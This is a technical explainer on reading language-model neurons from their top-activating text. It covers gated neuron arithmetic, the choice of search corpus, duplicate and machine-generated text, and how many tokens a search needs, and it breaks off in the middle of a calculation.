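# Interpreting neurons in language models from the text that activates them most

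## What a neuron is, and what its top-activating examples are

Researchers can investigate what a single neuron in a language model does by reading its top-activating examples, the passages of text that it responds to most strongly. To find them, they run the model over a large body of text and record how strongly the neuron responds to each word. They then look for what the top passages have in common and use it to make a first guess at the neuron's function. This method is part of interpretability, the area of AI research that studies what neural networks learn and how they arrive at their outputs.

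### The residual stream and the MLP layer

A language model takes in text as tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and predicts the next token. It first converts each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. In OLMo-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, each vector has 4,096 numbers. A stack of layers then revises the vector at each position, and the model uses the final version to compute a score for every token in its vocabulary.

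The layers revise by adding. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe the work of one layer in a form that comes down to this:

new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call the vector that accumulates in this way the residual stream. Each component only adds to it, so the final vector equals the token's starting vector plus every component's contribution. It therefore makes sense to ask what one small component contributed.

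Attention carries information from one position to another. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, or feed-forward layer) processes each position separately, so a neuron in it receives only the vector at its own position. Attention has already copied information about earlier words into that vector. In a model that generates text from left to right, a neuron's activation on a token therefore depends only on that token and the text before it.

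### One neuron

An MLP layer multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix, which yields a longer list of numbers, applies a nonlinear function to each number separately, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to get back to the original length. Each entry in the longer list is a neuron. OLMo-7B has 11,008 of them in each of its 32 layers, 352,256 in all. In the older and simpler design, a neuron computes

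activation = f(w_in · x)

and adds activation × w_out to the residual stream. Here x is the vector at the current position after a rescaling step (layer normalisation), and w_in and w_out are two vectors of the same length as x, which stay constant once training ends. The dot stands for multiplying matching entries and summing, so w_in · x is large when x points in much the same direction as w_in. The activation is a single number, and it alone varies from token to token. The line along which the neuron pushes the stream never does. Asking what a neuron does therefore means asking two things: on which text is the activation large, and what happens when the model adds w_out? Top-activating examples bear mainly on the first.

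The function f is also the reason to single out neurons. It acts on each entry of the list separately, which sets these axes apart from every other direction in the space. Barez and colleagues call such axes a "privileged basis". The residual stream has no such operation, so rotating its axes would not change the computation. In the MLP, there is at least some reason to expect that a concept the model represents might line up with a single neuron, though it may not.

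Three choices of f come up again and again, and Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, gives the formulas:

- ReLU(z) = max(0, z)
- GELU(z) = z × Φ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z
- Swish(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z))

| z | ReLU | GELU | Swish |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0 | −0.004 | −0.14 |
| −1 | 0 | −0.16 | −0.27 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
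| 3 | 3 | 3.00 | 2.86 |

ReLU never goes below zero. GELU falls to about −0.17 and Swish to about −0.28, and both then rise back towards zero as z decreases further. A neuron of the older design can therefore have large activations only in the positive direction.

### Gated neurons

Most current models use a different kind of neuron. Building on an earlier gated layer by Dauphin and colleagues, Shazeer multiplied the output of the nonlinear function by a second dot product that passes through no function at all. A gated neuron has two input vectors, w_gate and w_in, and they give two numbers, the gate value and the linear value:

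x_gate = w_gate · x
x_in = w_in · x

activation = Swish(x_gate) × x_in

As before, the neuron adds activation × w_out to the residual stream. This version goes by the name SwiGLU; with GELU in place of Swish it becomes GeGLU. (Some papers call w_in the "up" weights and w_out the "down" weights.)

Model developers adopted the design for a modest reduction in prediction error. In a test that held the number of parameters constant, log-perplexity, a measure of that error, was 1.636 for SwiGLU and 1.633 for GeGLU at the end of training, compared with 1.677 for ReLU. Shazeer offered no explanation and credited "divine benevolence". *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that adopted SwiGLU. OLMo also uses it, and Google's Gemma uses GeGLU.

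A toy case shows what changes. Suppose the residual stream had three entries instead of 4,096, and take a neuron with

w_gate = (1, 1, 0), w_in = (0, 1, −1), w_out = (0, 0.5, 1).

On one token the stream holds x = (1, 1, −2). The gate value is 1 + 1 = 2 and the linear value is 1 + 2 = 3. Swish(2) is about 1.76, so the activation is 1.76 × 3 = 5.28, and the neuron adds (0, 2.64, 5.28) to the stream. On another token x = (3, −1, 2). The gate value is again 2, but the linear value is now −1 − 2 = −3. The activation is −5.28, and the neuron adds (0, −2.64, −5.28), the negative of what it added on the first token.

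An ungated Swish neuron's activation can't go below about −0.28. A gated neuron multiplies the Swish of its gate value by a linear value, so its activation has no lower bound. It can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and each extreme may have its own set of triggering texts. At x_gate = −10, Swish is about −0.0005, so the activation stays close to zero unless the linear value is enormous. When the gate value is only slightly negative, Swish is also slightly negative, and the activation has the opposite sign to the linear value. There are therefore four combinations of gate and linear signs to distinguish, two for each sign of the activation.

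Which pole counts as positive is a matter of convention. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) points out that reversing the signs of both w_in and w_out doesn't change the neuron's effect on the stream. The reversal does, however, turn every positive activation into a negative one. That paper lists extremes of 5.12 and −3.48 for one neuron in the last layer of OLMo-7B, while *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026), which presents a tool for browsing such neurons, lists 3.48 and −5.12 for the same neuron. Anyone comparing poles between two sources should first check that both use the same sign convention.

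### A top-activating example

A top-activating example is a stretch of text containing a token on which the neuron's activation is among the most extreme in the whole search. The reader sees the token, the text leading up to it, and usually a few tokens after it.

For their 2025 paper, Gerstner and Schütze ran OLMo-7B over about 20 million tokens of Dolma, the public dataset used to train OLMo. One neuron they looked at was 28.9766 (neuron 9,766 in layer 28, counting both from zero). Its highest activation, 18.63, was on the token "Oh" in the passage "Could have saved myself some time. Oh, well".

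The continuation cannot have caused the activation, since the model had not yet processed it, but it shows what a good prediction would have been at that point. The model scores each candidate next token by comparing the final residual stream with a vector for that token, and one can make the same comparison with w_out alone. For this neuron, the closest tokens are forms of "well". So on "Oh" the neuron adds a large multiple of a vector that favours "well", in a place where "well" is about to come. The lowest activation in the sample was −3.66, on "more" in "Seek to understand them more fully". It is a fifth the size of the activation on "Oh" and much harder to interpret.

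One example is not enough to identify what a neuron responds to. "Oh" in that passage would fit a neuron for interjections, mild regret, chatty blog prose or the start of a sentence, and only further examples can distinguish these possibilities. Neuron 28.9766 is also an unusually clear case. Gerstner and Schütze chose their case studies from neurons whose output vectors point sharply at a few tokens, and they concede that one could accuse them of cherry-picking.

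### Neurons that respond to several things

Often the top examples have no single theme. A neuron that responds to several seemingly unrelated things is called polysemantic. Under Barez and colleagues' strict definition, the neuron's activation must be large for two distinct concepts, and changing the activation must alter the model's behaviour in connection with both. A mixed list of top examples therefore suggests polysemanticity but does not prove it, because reading the list does not show what happens when the activation is changed.

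The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the idea that a model represents many more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is whatever in the model's activations corresponds to a concept. A space of d dimensions has at most d directions at right angles to each other, but it can have a great many that are nearly so. If each text involves only a few features, the interference between them is tolerable. Most features then lie at an angle to the neuron axes, and each neuron takes part in many of them. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) produced superposition in small artificial networks, where clean and polysemantic neurons appeared together, and reported that neurons in the first MLP layer of real language models are often extremely polysemantic. Superposition remains a hypothesis for large models, and Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can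 also arise in networks that have neurons to spare.

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to undo the mixing. A sparse autoencoder is a small network, trained separately, that takes the activations h at one place in the model, converts them into a much longer list z in which nearly every entry is zero, and rebuilds h from z. Training minimises

‖h − rebuilt h‖² + λ × (sum of the absolute values in z)

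where the first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards using few entries, with λ setting the balance. The hope is that each entry of z will stand for one thing. A transcoder, the subject of *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), has similar parts and a different target: from the input of an MLP layer it learns to produce that layer's output, so that it stands in for the layer's computation.

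Neither removes the need for top-activating examples, because the entries of z come without labels and researchers learn what they represent largely by collecting the text that activates them most. Researchers disagree about how much clearer these entries are than plain neurons. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that the difference is small.

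### How the method developed

Researchers inspected single neurons by hand before transformers existed. By 2015 they had found neurons in recurrent networks, an earlier design, that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) lists the ten words that most activated particular neurons in a translation model. One list held nine names of months and the word "presidential". Another was mostly negations ("no", "not", "neither", "nor") but also included "appeal". The paper also describes a neuron whose activation was strongly positive on present-tense verbs such as "Supports" and strongly negative on past-tense verbs such as "misappropriated". The word lists were secondary to the paper's main technique, which trained a classifier to predict grammatical labels from the activations and then ranked neurons by their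 weight in it. Researchers using this technique had to decide in advance what to look for.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) studied neurons mainly through their top examples. They treated each neuron of a transformer as a stored key-value pair, in which the input vector is a key that matches certain patterns in the text and the output vector is the value the neuron outputs when the key matches. To find the patterns, they sampled 10 neurons from each layer of a 16-layer model and computed each neuron's activation on every prefix of every sentence in the model's training set. Graduate students then read the 25 top prefixes for each of the 160 neurons and described any pattern that occurred in at least three.

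They found at least one pattern for every neuron and 3.6 on average, and the patterns covered 65 to 80 per cent of the prefixes. In the lower layers, a neuron's prefixes often shared only a last word, such as "substitutes". In the upper layers, they tended to share a subject, such as television shows. A pattern had to appear in only three of a neuron's 25 prefixes to count, and an average of 3.6 patterns hardly suggests that each neuron has a single meaning. Still, the result is strong evidence that a neuron's top examples are not random.

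Later work focused on covering more neurons. Neel Nanda's website Neuroscope (2022) gave each neuron in a range of models its own page of top-activating texts. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* used GPT-4 to write descriptions of neurons in the older model GPT-2 from such texts. Both projects studied ungated neurons, for which the largest positive activations are the obvious ones to collect. *Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP Neurons* released top-activating snippets for a gated model, and Gerstner and Schütze's GLUScope began keeping separate examples for each sign combination.

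The method has lasted partly because it doesn't require training a second network or labelling data. A sparse autoencoder has to be trained, and repeating the training from a different random start may yield a substantially different set of features. A neuron is part of the model itself, so it is the same for everyone who downloads the model. Because the method doesn't need labelled data, it can find patterns that nobody thought to look for.

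Anyone with the model can also check an example directly by running the passage through it again, confirming the activation, then altering the text to see whether the activation falls. Geva and colleagues did this for 1,600 neurons, deleting the first, the last or a random token from each of the top 50 examples. Deleting the last token changed the activation more than deleting the first. Deleting the last token had less effect in the upper layers, as one would expect if neurons there respond more to the subject of a passage than to its final word.

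## Choosing the text to search

A neuron computes the same function on all text, but a search shows its activations only on the passages searched. Suppose a neuron's activation reaches 12 on closing brackets in Python code and 5 at the end of a recipe's list of ingredients. Its top examples will be brackets in a corpus (a body of text) taken from GitHub, but ingredient lists in a corpus of cookery sites. A reader who sees only the ingredient lists can't tell that 5 is a modest activation for this neuron.

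No corpus contains every passage a model might be given. The natural place to start is the model's training data, because training adjusted the neuron's weights to predict that text. If the neuron responds to something odd, the cause is probably in that data.

### Dolma and OLMo

For most models, outsiders can't search the training text. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) lists Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen among the models whose developers released the weights without the data. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) published Dolma alongside OLMo because documentation of training data usually lacks the detail needed to reproduce or fully understand the work, according to *OLMo* (2024). Gerstner and Schütze consider OLMo an especially good choice for neuron research for the same reason.

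Version 1.6 of Dolma holds about 3.06 trillion tokens in 4.4 billion documents. Gerstner and Schütze released a Dolma sample of 45,734 texts. The last column below shows how many documents of each kind to expect in a random draw of that size.

| Source | Billions of tokens | Share of tokens | Expected documents in the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages (Common Crawl) | 2,479 | 81% | 39,100 |
| Code (GitHub) | 411 | 13% | 2,200 |
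| Social media (Reddit) | 89 | 3% | 3,950 |
| Papers (Semantic Scholar) | 70 | 2% | 410 |
| Books (Project Gutenberg) | 6 | 0.2% | 0.6 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 4.3 | 0.1% | 65 |

Such a draw therefore contains less than one book on average. Gerstner and Schütze also cut every text at 1,024 tokens, which would leave only the first few pages of a book. If OLMo has a neuron for the dialogue of nineteenth-century novels, a search of this kind will probably make it look like a neuron for something else.

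Dolma's filters remove other kinds of text almost entirely. Soldaini and colleagues kept a web page only if a language classifier scored it at least 0.5 for English, which discarded 61.7 per cent of the web data. They also deleted paragraphs that don't end in punctuation, which removes menus, headings and presumably some verse, and used two more classifiers to remove sentences that looked hateful or sexually explicit. In pages with a few email addresses or phone numbers, they replaced each one with a placeholder, so a neuron that responds to email addresses may appear to respond to the placeholder. They dropped data-heavy files such as JSON and CSV from the GitHub data, and removed all comments shorter than 500 characters from the Reddit data.

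The usual search covers 20 million tokens, about one in 150,000 of the tokens in the training data. Having the training data public therefore helps less with the search itself than with checking afterward whether the model saw more text like a strange example the search turned up.

Ai2 trained Olmo 3, released in November 2025, on newer data called Dolma 3, a name that covers two quite different collections. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a pool of 9.31 trillion tokens and a training mix of 5.93 trillion, which the team made from the pool by dropping some text and repeating other text. Code grew from 137 billion tokens in the pool to 409 billion in the mix, and mathematical web pages from 34 billion to 152 billion. Reddit and Project Gutenberg are no longer among the sources, while text from academic PDFs makes up 13.6 per cent of the mix. Ai2's download page for *Dolma 3 Pool* directs anyone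 who wants the data Olmo 3 trained on to the mix instead.

The mix has the right proportions for a neuron search, but some pages are deliberately repeated. In the Olmo 3 team's example of its method, the worst 40 per cent of web pages are removed and the best 5 per cent appear seven times. The classifier that scored the pages was trained with positive examples that included answers to questions on Reddit and conversations with chatbots, so a random sample of the mix will lean towards pages that read like explanations.

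Developers have since continued to release open models with open data. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*, from 30 November 2026, announced five small base models with their training data and 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. Four-fifths of the models' layers use recurrence instead of full attention, so findings about neurons in the original OLMo may not apply to them.

### The Pile, OpenWebText, FineWeb and chat logs

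Researchers working on other models have mostly also searched text close to the training data. The Pile, a collection of about 387 billion tokens from many hand-picked sources, is the training set of GPT-J, GPT-NeoX and the Pythia models, so it is the obvious corpus to search for their neurons. OpenWebText is a public imitation of WebText, GPT-2's unreleased training set of web pages selected using Reddit votes. Nanda's Neuroscope used OpenWebText for GPT-2 and the Pile for models trained on it. OpenAI had access to WebText and took the excerpts for its GPT-2 descriptions from it.

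FineWeb, a large filtered crawl of the English web, is useful for studying models such as Llama, whose training data outsiders cannot inspect. It is only a guess at that data, though probably a good one for the web portion. It also doesn't cover the last stage of training, in which developers use conversations to turn a base model into an assistant. Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, studied an assistant version of Llama 3.1 and searched both FineWeb and LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations between people and chatbots. Chat logs contain text that is scarce on web pages, such as instructions, refusals, apologies, and requests to rewrite the previous answer.

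The variety of the text matters, as well as its closeness to the training data. Soldaini and colleagues trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on 150 billion tokens from each of several corpora and measured how well each model predicted text from hundreds of domains. Models trained on the Pile or Dolma did reasonably well across these domains, while those trained on C4 or RefinedWeb, which consist entirely of web pages, did clearly worse. The experiment concerned training, but it has a fairly direct implication for searching. If a model learns little about a domain from a corpus, the corpus must contain few or no passages from that domain, and a search would need such passages to reveal a neuron for it.

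### The interpretability illusion

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known evidence that the corpus can mislead. BERT is an older language model that reads a whole sentence at once and represents it as a vector. The researchers searched four datasets for the sentences that most activated individual units of BERT. The datasets were questions from Quora, questions paired with sentences from Wikipedia, ordinary Wikipedia text, and books. The last two resemble BERT's training data.

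A unit's top sentences within one dataset often had a clear theme, but the same unit often had a different, equally clear theme in another dataset. The researchers' main example is unit 221, whose top sentences support conflicting interpretations depending on the dataset. Someone who had looked at only one dataset would have given a simple, confident and wrong description of the unit. Directions made by combining many units behaved the same way.

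One of the three explanations Bolukbasi and colleagues give for the illusion is that each dataset covers a narrow slice of possible English sentences. For example, a unit's activation might be a + b, where a measures how formal a sentence is and b measures how much it has to do with travel. Sentences in an encyclopaedia are all formal, so a hardly varies and the top examples are about travel. In a set of questions from holidaymakers, b hardly varies, so the top examples are the most formal questions. Each dataset therefore reveals only one of the two properties that the unit responds to.

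Another explanation is that BERT's vectors place similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to resemble each other. A direction chosen at random can then have a coherent list of top examples without representing anything. The remaining explanation is human error, since people shown a short list of sentences will find a pattern in it. This is also a concern for Geva and colleagues' study, because it set a low bar for what counted as a pattern.

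The paper distinguishes three kinds of direction. Some track a concept across all the datasets, some track it throughout a single dataset, and some only seem to have a meaning among the few sentences that activate them most. The top examples from one corpus look much the same in all three cases, so the researchers advise testing on several corpora.

The paper is often cited, but it is not very clear how much of this applies to the neurons of current models. The units it studied were entries in BERT's final vector for the marker placed at the start of every input, not hidden units of an MLP layer. No nonlinear function acts on these entries one by one, so it is not very surprising that random directions did about as well. There is more reason to expect an MLP neuron to have a meaning of its own. The point about narrow datasets, however, applies to neurons of every kind.

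Later work has supplied evidence on both sides. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, a 2023 paper on small transformers, reported that a simplified version of a model can match the original closely on its training distribution but diverge from it on new kinds of input. A short description of a neuron is an extreme form of simplified model. In contrast, the interpretability company Goodfire argued in 2026 that neurons in current models are far cleaner than most researchers had assumed. Goodfire removed the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its MLP weights on each token, and the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. According to its analysis, most neurons activate in one context and for one reason.

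### The objection from prompt distribution

In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous writer testingthewaters (2026) accepts Goodfire's findings but objects to the text they are based on. Much of the interest in interpreting language models comes from the worry that a model will do something harmful in a situation nobody foresaw. Explanations meant to address that worry have to hold in unfamiliar situations, and success on ordinary documents is weak evidence that they will. The proposed standard is that an explanation of what the model is doing should be more informative than reading the prompt.

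It also lists five kinds of text on which testingthewaters would like to see the methods tried:

- prompts containing a newly invented pattern that the model must work out as it reads, such as observations from a randomly generated environment
- gibberish
- "glitch tokens", rare vocabulary entries that cause erratic behaviour, and other strings with a similar effect
- system prompts and the documents in which developers set out a model's intended character, to which late training may have given special weight
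- jailbreaks, meaning prompts written to get around a model's safeguards, and other malicious requests

Pretraining corpora contain little of the text most relevant to misuse, partly by design. Dolma's filters target hateful and explicit sentences, and its Reddit portion excludes posts from about 26,000 banned or adult forums. The Olmo 3 team kept conversations and other task-like data out of the main pretraining stage altogether. A researcher who reads a neuron's top examples from Dolma is therefore seeing text chosen after much of the misuse-related material was removed.

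Still, the post reports no experiments, so it gives a reason to doubt that descriptions will transfer but no example of one that failed. Much of this can be tested fairly easily, since the search doesn't have to use web pages. A researcher can run the model over ten thousand jailbreak prompts and record each neuron's activations as before. If a neuron described as responding to cookery reaches twice its previous maximum on a jailbreak, the description was incomplete. If it stays near zero, or activates only where the jailbreak mentions food, the result supports the description. The neuron's output vector is the same on every text, so whatever a reader has learned from that vector still applies, although its effects later in the model may differ.

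No choice of corpus can cover a kind of prompt that nobody has thought to include. The objection still fully applies to such prompts, and it applies equally to sparse autoencoders, whose features researchers also label by running the model over a chosen body of text.

### Duplicates, boilerplate and machine-generated text

Even a well-matched corpus contains text that distorts a list of top examples, most commonly copies of the same page. If a page occurs twelve times in the sample and activates a neuron strongly, it can take twelve of the sixteen places in the list. The list then seems to show a consistent theme, but it contains only five different texts. Gerstner and Schütze include each text in a list only once, which stops a long page from filling it, but they count copies of a text as separate texts.

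Deduplicated corpora still contain near-copies. In preparing Dolma 1.6, Soldaini and colleagues removed web pages with the same address, then identical documents, then identical paragraphs. Two copies of an article at different addresses, with a word or two changed in every paragraph, would pass all three checks. In the later work on Olmo 3, removing exact copies cut the number of web pages from 38.7 billion to 12.8 billion, and a search for near-copies then removed 23 per cent of those left. Combining datasets brings duplicates back. Held (2026) reports in *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* that when the Marin project merged 152 open datasets, 2.33 billion of the 18.71 billion documents were duplicates, or one in eight.

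For a list of top examples the remedy is easy, because the list is short. Take the set of all five-word sequences in each of two passages and compute

similarity = sequences in both passages / sequences in either passage

which is 1 for identical passages and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Passages above some threshold (the makers of FineWeb aimed at 75 per cent similarity when comparing whole documents) count as one example, and the next distinct passage moves up to fill the gap. It is better to do this after the search than before. The model saw the copies in training, and anyone who wants to know how often a neuron activates on its training data should leave them in.

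Boilerplate such as cookie notices, licence headers and "leave a reply" boxes recurs across millions of unrelated sites, and it is harder to spot because the surrounding pages differ. The substring filter for Dolma 3 removed 14 per cent of the text by cutting repeated stretches of 500 bytes or more, but a one-line notice is much shorter than 500 bytes. When all the top examples of a neuron come from cookie notices, the neuron may respond to the notice as a whole, to the idea of consent, or to the word "accept" in any setting. Deciding between these requires examples from outside cookie notices, such as sentences about consent in other settings.

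Machine-generated text causes stranger problems, and Gerstner and Schütze found one with neuron 30.10972 of OLMo-7B. Judging by its output vector, the neuron promotes the word "when" if its activation is negative. One of its strongly negative activations was on the final "at" of "puts you on multiple webpages at". "At when" makes no sense here and hardly ever occurs in English, but the text's actual continuation, "as soon as", is no better.

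They traced the passage to a web page that no longer exists, and found what seems to be another version of it on a document-sharing site, this time with "at when". They conjecture that the original said "at once", and that software for disguising copied articles replaced "once" with "as soon as" in one version and "when" in the other. Many of the neuron's other large negative activations fit this account, since they fall on "at" where "once" would naturally follow. If the conjecture is right, the neuron responds to a real regularity in the training data, one produced by spam. A reader with only the top examples and a sense of good English would have called it uninterpretable. Text of this kind must have become more common since, as language models now write much of what appears on the web.

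Dolma contains very little text in languages other than English, but Gerstner and Schütze came across some French sentences. As a result, a neuron that specialises in French can have a list with two French examples at the top and fourteen unrelated English ones below. The lack of other languages is a more serious problem for a multilingual model, and the answer is to search a corpus in the language concerned. Ai2's *How researchers adapted Dolma for better Thai language models* describes a Thai corpus of 47 billion tokens that researchers built with Dolma's tools.

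Code raises a similar but milder difficulty. It makes up 13 per cent of Dolma but is much rarer in corpora drawn from ordinary web pages, such as FineWeb. A neuron that responds to the "for" of a Python loop might therefore look like a preposition neuron in a search of FineWeb. The mix of programming languages also matters. Dolma 3's code was shifted towards Python and away from Java, which will affect what a search of the training mix finds.

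### Checking a reading on a second corpus

The second corpus should be a different kind of text from the first. FineWeb, C4 and most of Dolma come from Common Crawl, so finding the same theme for a neuron in all three amounts to only one test. Chat logs, code, scientific papers or fiction contrast better with web text.

Before looking at the new results, the researcher should write down which tokens should have a large activation if the current reading is right, and which similar tokens should not. This gives some protection against finding patterns nearly everywhere, as Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators did. The researcher then runs the search as before, with the same limit on the length of each text.

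Comparing corpora requires the activation values themselves, since every corpus has a top example, even if its activation is weak. For example, neuron 28.9766 of OLMo-7B reached 18.63 on "Oh" in Dolma, just before the word "well". If the highest activations in a collection of film scripts were around 17 and fell on "Oh" and "Ah" before "well", they would support the interpretation based on Dolma. If they were around 2 and fell on commas, they would provide little evidence, because 2 is weak for this neuron and the commas may be unrelated to its main role. Activations of 25 on the names of characters would mean that the Dolma list had shown a secondary use of the neuron. Merging the two lists and sorting them by activation makes such cases easy to see.

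The researcher can also work in the opposite direction, starting from the description. This means finding passages in the second corpus that fit it, here places where "well" follows an interjection, and looking up the neuron's activation on each. This check can find passages that should have activated the neuron but didn't, which a top-activating list leaves out. If the activation is large on the "Oh" of film scripts and near zero on the "Oh" of chat logs, the neuron responds to something narrower than "Oh" before "well", and the next step is to look for what the scripts share with Dolma that the chat logs lack.

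## How many tokens to search and how many examples to keep

After choosing a corpus, a researcher must decide how many tokens to run through the model and how many of the strongest examples to keep for each neuron. Searching more tokens can turn up rarer contexts, and keeping more examples lets a reader see more of what the search found.

### What earlier searches used

The usual figure of 20 million tokens comes from *Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023), a study of OPT, a family of open models from Meta with ReLU neurons and up to 66 billion parameters. The study used more than 20 million tokens to count neurons that never activate, and a little over 5 million for everything else. It recorded whether each neuron was on or off and collected no top examples. Gerstner and Schütze took the figure from it in 2025 to search for top examples in OLMo-7B, whose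 neurons are gated. They used it again in 2026 for GLUScope, adding that they wanted to keep the dataset lightweight.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) used 100 million tokens to look for neurons that activate on the same text in every one of five copies of GPT-2, which differed only in their random starting point. The search relied on correlations between neurons' activations, which depend on all the tokens, so the figure is little guide to how many tokens are needed to find a neuron's top examples.

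Choi and colleagues searched less text than the size of their sources suggests. They drew on 10 billion tokens of FineWeb and a million chat conversations, but they cut each conversation off at 95 tokens and used equal numbers of web and chat texts. If they took one text from each conversation, that allows about two million texts, or 190 million tokens, which they divided equally into training, validation and test sets. The example command in the code from Transluce, the lab that published the work, runs a search of similar size, over a million texts of 95 tokens, and keeps 100 examples per neuron. Each text starts with the same 30 tokens, the standard opening of a Llama chat, so a million texts hold at most 65 million tokens of varied text.

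Sources give different lengths for the texts in Nanda's Neuroscope. *Neuron to Graph* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) reports 20 examples of 1,024 tokens for each neuron of a six-layer model, while Gerstner and Schütze give 2,048 tokens for Neuroscope in general. Both may be right, because the site covers many models.

| Search | Model | Tokens searched | Tokens per text | Examples kept | Stated reason or purpose |
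|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geva and colleagues | 16-layer model trained on WikiText-103 | Whole training set, about 103 million | One sentence | 25 | Patterns should come from training text |
| Neuroscope | Six-layer model described by Foote and colleagues | More than 20 million | 1,024 | 20 | Public website for browsing neurons |
| Voita and colleagues | OPT, 125 million to 66 billion parameters | Over 20 million for never-active neurons, over 5 million otherwise | Up to 2,048 | None | More text for the count of never-active neurons |
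| Gurnee and colleagues | GPT-2 small and medium, Pythia-160M | 100 million | 512 | None | Matching neurons across models |
| Choi and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Probably under 200 million | 95 | Separate lists for each pole | Web and chat text, for a wide range of behaviour |
| Gerstner and Schütze | OLMo-7B | Just over 20 million | Up to 1,024 | 16 per sign combination | Precedent, and a small dataset |

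The reasons in the last column concern purpose, precedent and convenience, and have little to do with how rare a context the search should catch. Geva and colleagues argue for searching training text because they assume that a neuron's stored patterns come from it. They require a pattern to occur in at least 3 of the top 25 prefixes because three random sentences would be unlikely to share one, but they don't explain why they chose 25. Choi and colleagues argue for mixing web and chat text, but they took their method of scoring descriptions, which uses top examples and a few random texts, from OpenAI's work on GPT-2.

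Text length affects the results too. Geva and colleagues split their corpus into sentences to make annotation simpler, so no neuron in their study could respond to anything in an earlier sentence. Voita and colleagues found neurons in OPT whose activation depends on a token's position in the text, including some that activate only beyond a certain position. If that position is the thousandth token, a search of 95-token texts will never activate the neuron. But short texts give more variety for the same number of tokens. A sample of 20 million tokens in 65-token pieces draws from about 308,000 places in a corpus, whereas the Dolma sample behind GLUScope has 45,734 texts.

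### Rare contexts

Suppose a neuron has its strongest activations in a context that occurs once in every 10 million tokens. (The figures that follow are arithmetic for illustration, not measurements on a model.) A search of n tokens will contain on average

λ = n / 10,000,000

occurrences of the context, and if they fall independently of each other, the chance of finding none is e^(−λ).

| Tokens searched | Expected occurrences | Chance of finding none | Chance of finding at least 3 |
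|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 0.5 | 60.7% | 1.4% |
| 20 million | 2 | 13.5% | 32.3% |
| 100 million | 10 | 0.005% | 99.7% |
| 160 million | 16 | 0.00001% | over 99.9% |

A search of 20 million tokens misses the context altogether about one time in seven. When it does find the context, it usually finds only one or two occurrences, which is below Geva and colleagues' threshold of three, and a reader may dismiss so few as noise. The search must cover 160 million tokens to find 16 occurrences on average, enough to fill one of GLUScope's lists.

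A context that appears once in 10 million tokens would occur roughly 306,000 times in the whole of Dolma, which is often enough for training to shape a neuron around it.

Occurrences of a context also cluster within documents, so a small sample is more likely to miss the context than the table suggests. Suppose a context averages one occurrence per 10 million tokens but always occurs 20 times in the same document, as the name of a minor character in a novel might. Such a document appears on average once per 200 million tokens. A search of 20 million tokens would then contain an average of 0.1 such documents and miss the context 90 per cent of the time.

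It is therefore better to count documents than tokens for anything that belongs to a whole document, such as its language, subject or file format. If a subject occurs in one document out of 23,000, GLUScope's sample is expected to contain two documents on it, so the chance that the sample contains none is about the same 13.5 per cent, however many tokens each document has.

Neurons that look alike may also differ in how they respond to rare contexts. Gurnee and colleagues found more near-duplicate neurons within a single model than they expected. One explanation they consider is that the duplicates respond alike to common features but also respond to different sets of rarer ones. Another is that the duplicates are separate noisy estimates of the same thing. Very few of the pairs have nearly identical weights, which they take as support for both explanations. If the first is right, a small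 search could make two neurons look interchangeable when they aren't.

### How the maximum grows

A larger search also finds larger activations of the kind already seen, because it covers more tokens. How much larger depends on how quickly the probability of an activation falls as its size increases.

If activations were independent draws from a normal distribution, the expected maximum would be about 5.4 standard deviations above the mean for 20 million tokens and 6.4 for 10 billion, the size of Choi and colleagues' FineWeb pool. The larger search would take 500 times the computing and raise the expected maximum by about one standard deviation. The common approximation √(2 ln n) gives slightly higher values, 5.8 and 6.8, but the same difference.

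An exponential variable has a thicker tail. The expected maximum of n draws is close to (ln n + 0.58) times the mean, so it rises by about 36 per cent, from 17.4 times the mean for 20 million draws to 23.6 times for 10 billion. Sample size matters far more when the tail is thicker still. If the chance of exceeding t fell off as 1/t⁴, the same increase in draws would make the maximum nearly five times as large.

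Real activations need not follow any of these curves, and neurons differ from one another. Gurnee and colleagues computed the skew and kurtosis of each neuron's input to the nonlinearity over their 100 million tokens. Skew measures asymmetry, and kurtosis measures how much the extremes contribute. Most neurons had values close to those of a normal distribution, which has a skew of 0 and a kurtosis of 3. But the 1 to 5 per cent of neurons with a close match in the other copies of the model had very high skew and kurtosis. Their input was usually negative and occasionally very positive, as one would expect of a neuron that responds to one specific thing.

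It would be a mistake to conclude that a small sample is enough for the apparently normal majority. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, in standard deviations. A context that occurs once in 10 million tokens and takes the neuron to 20 standard deviations adds only

20⁴ / 10,000,000 = 0.016

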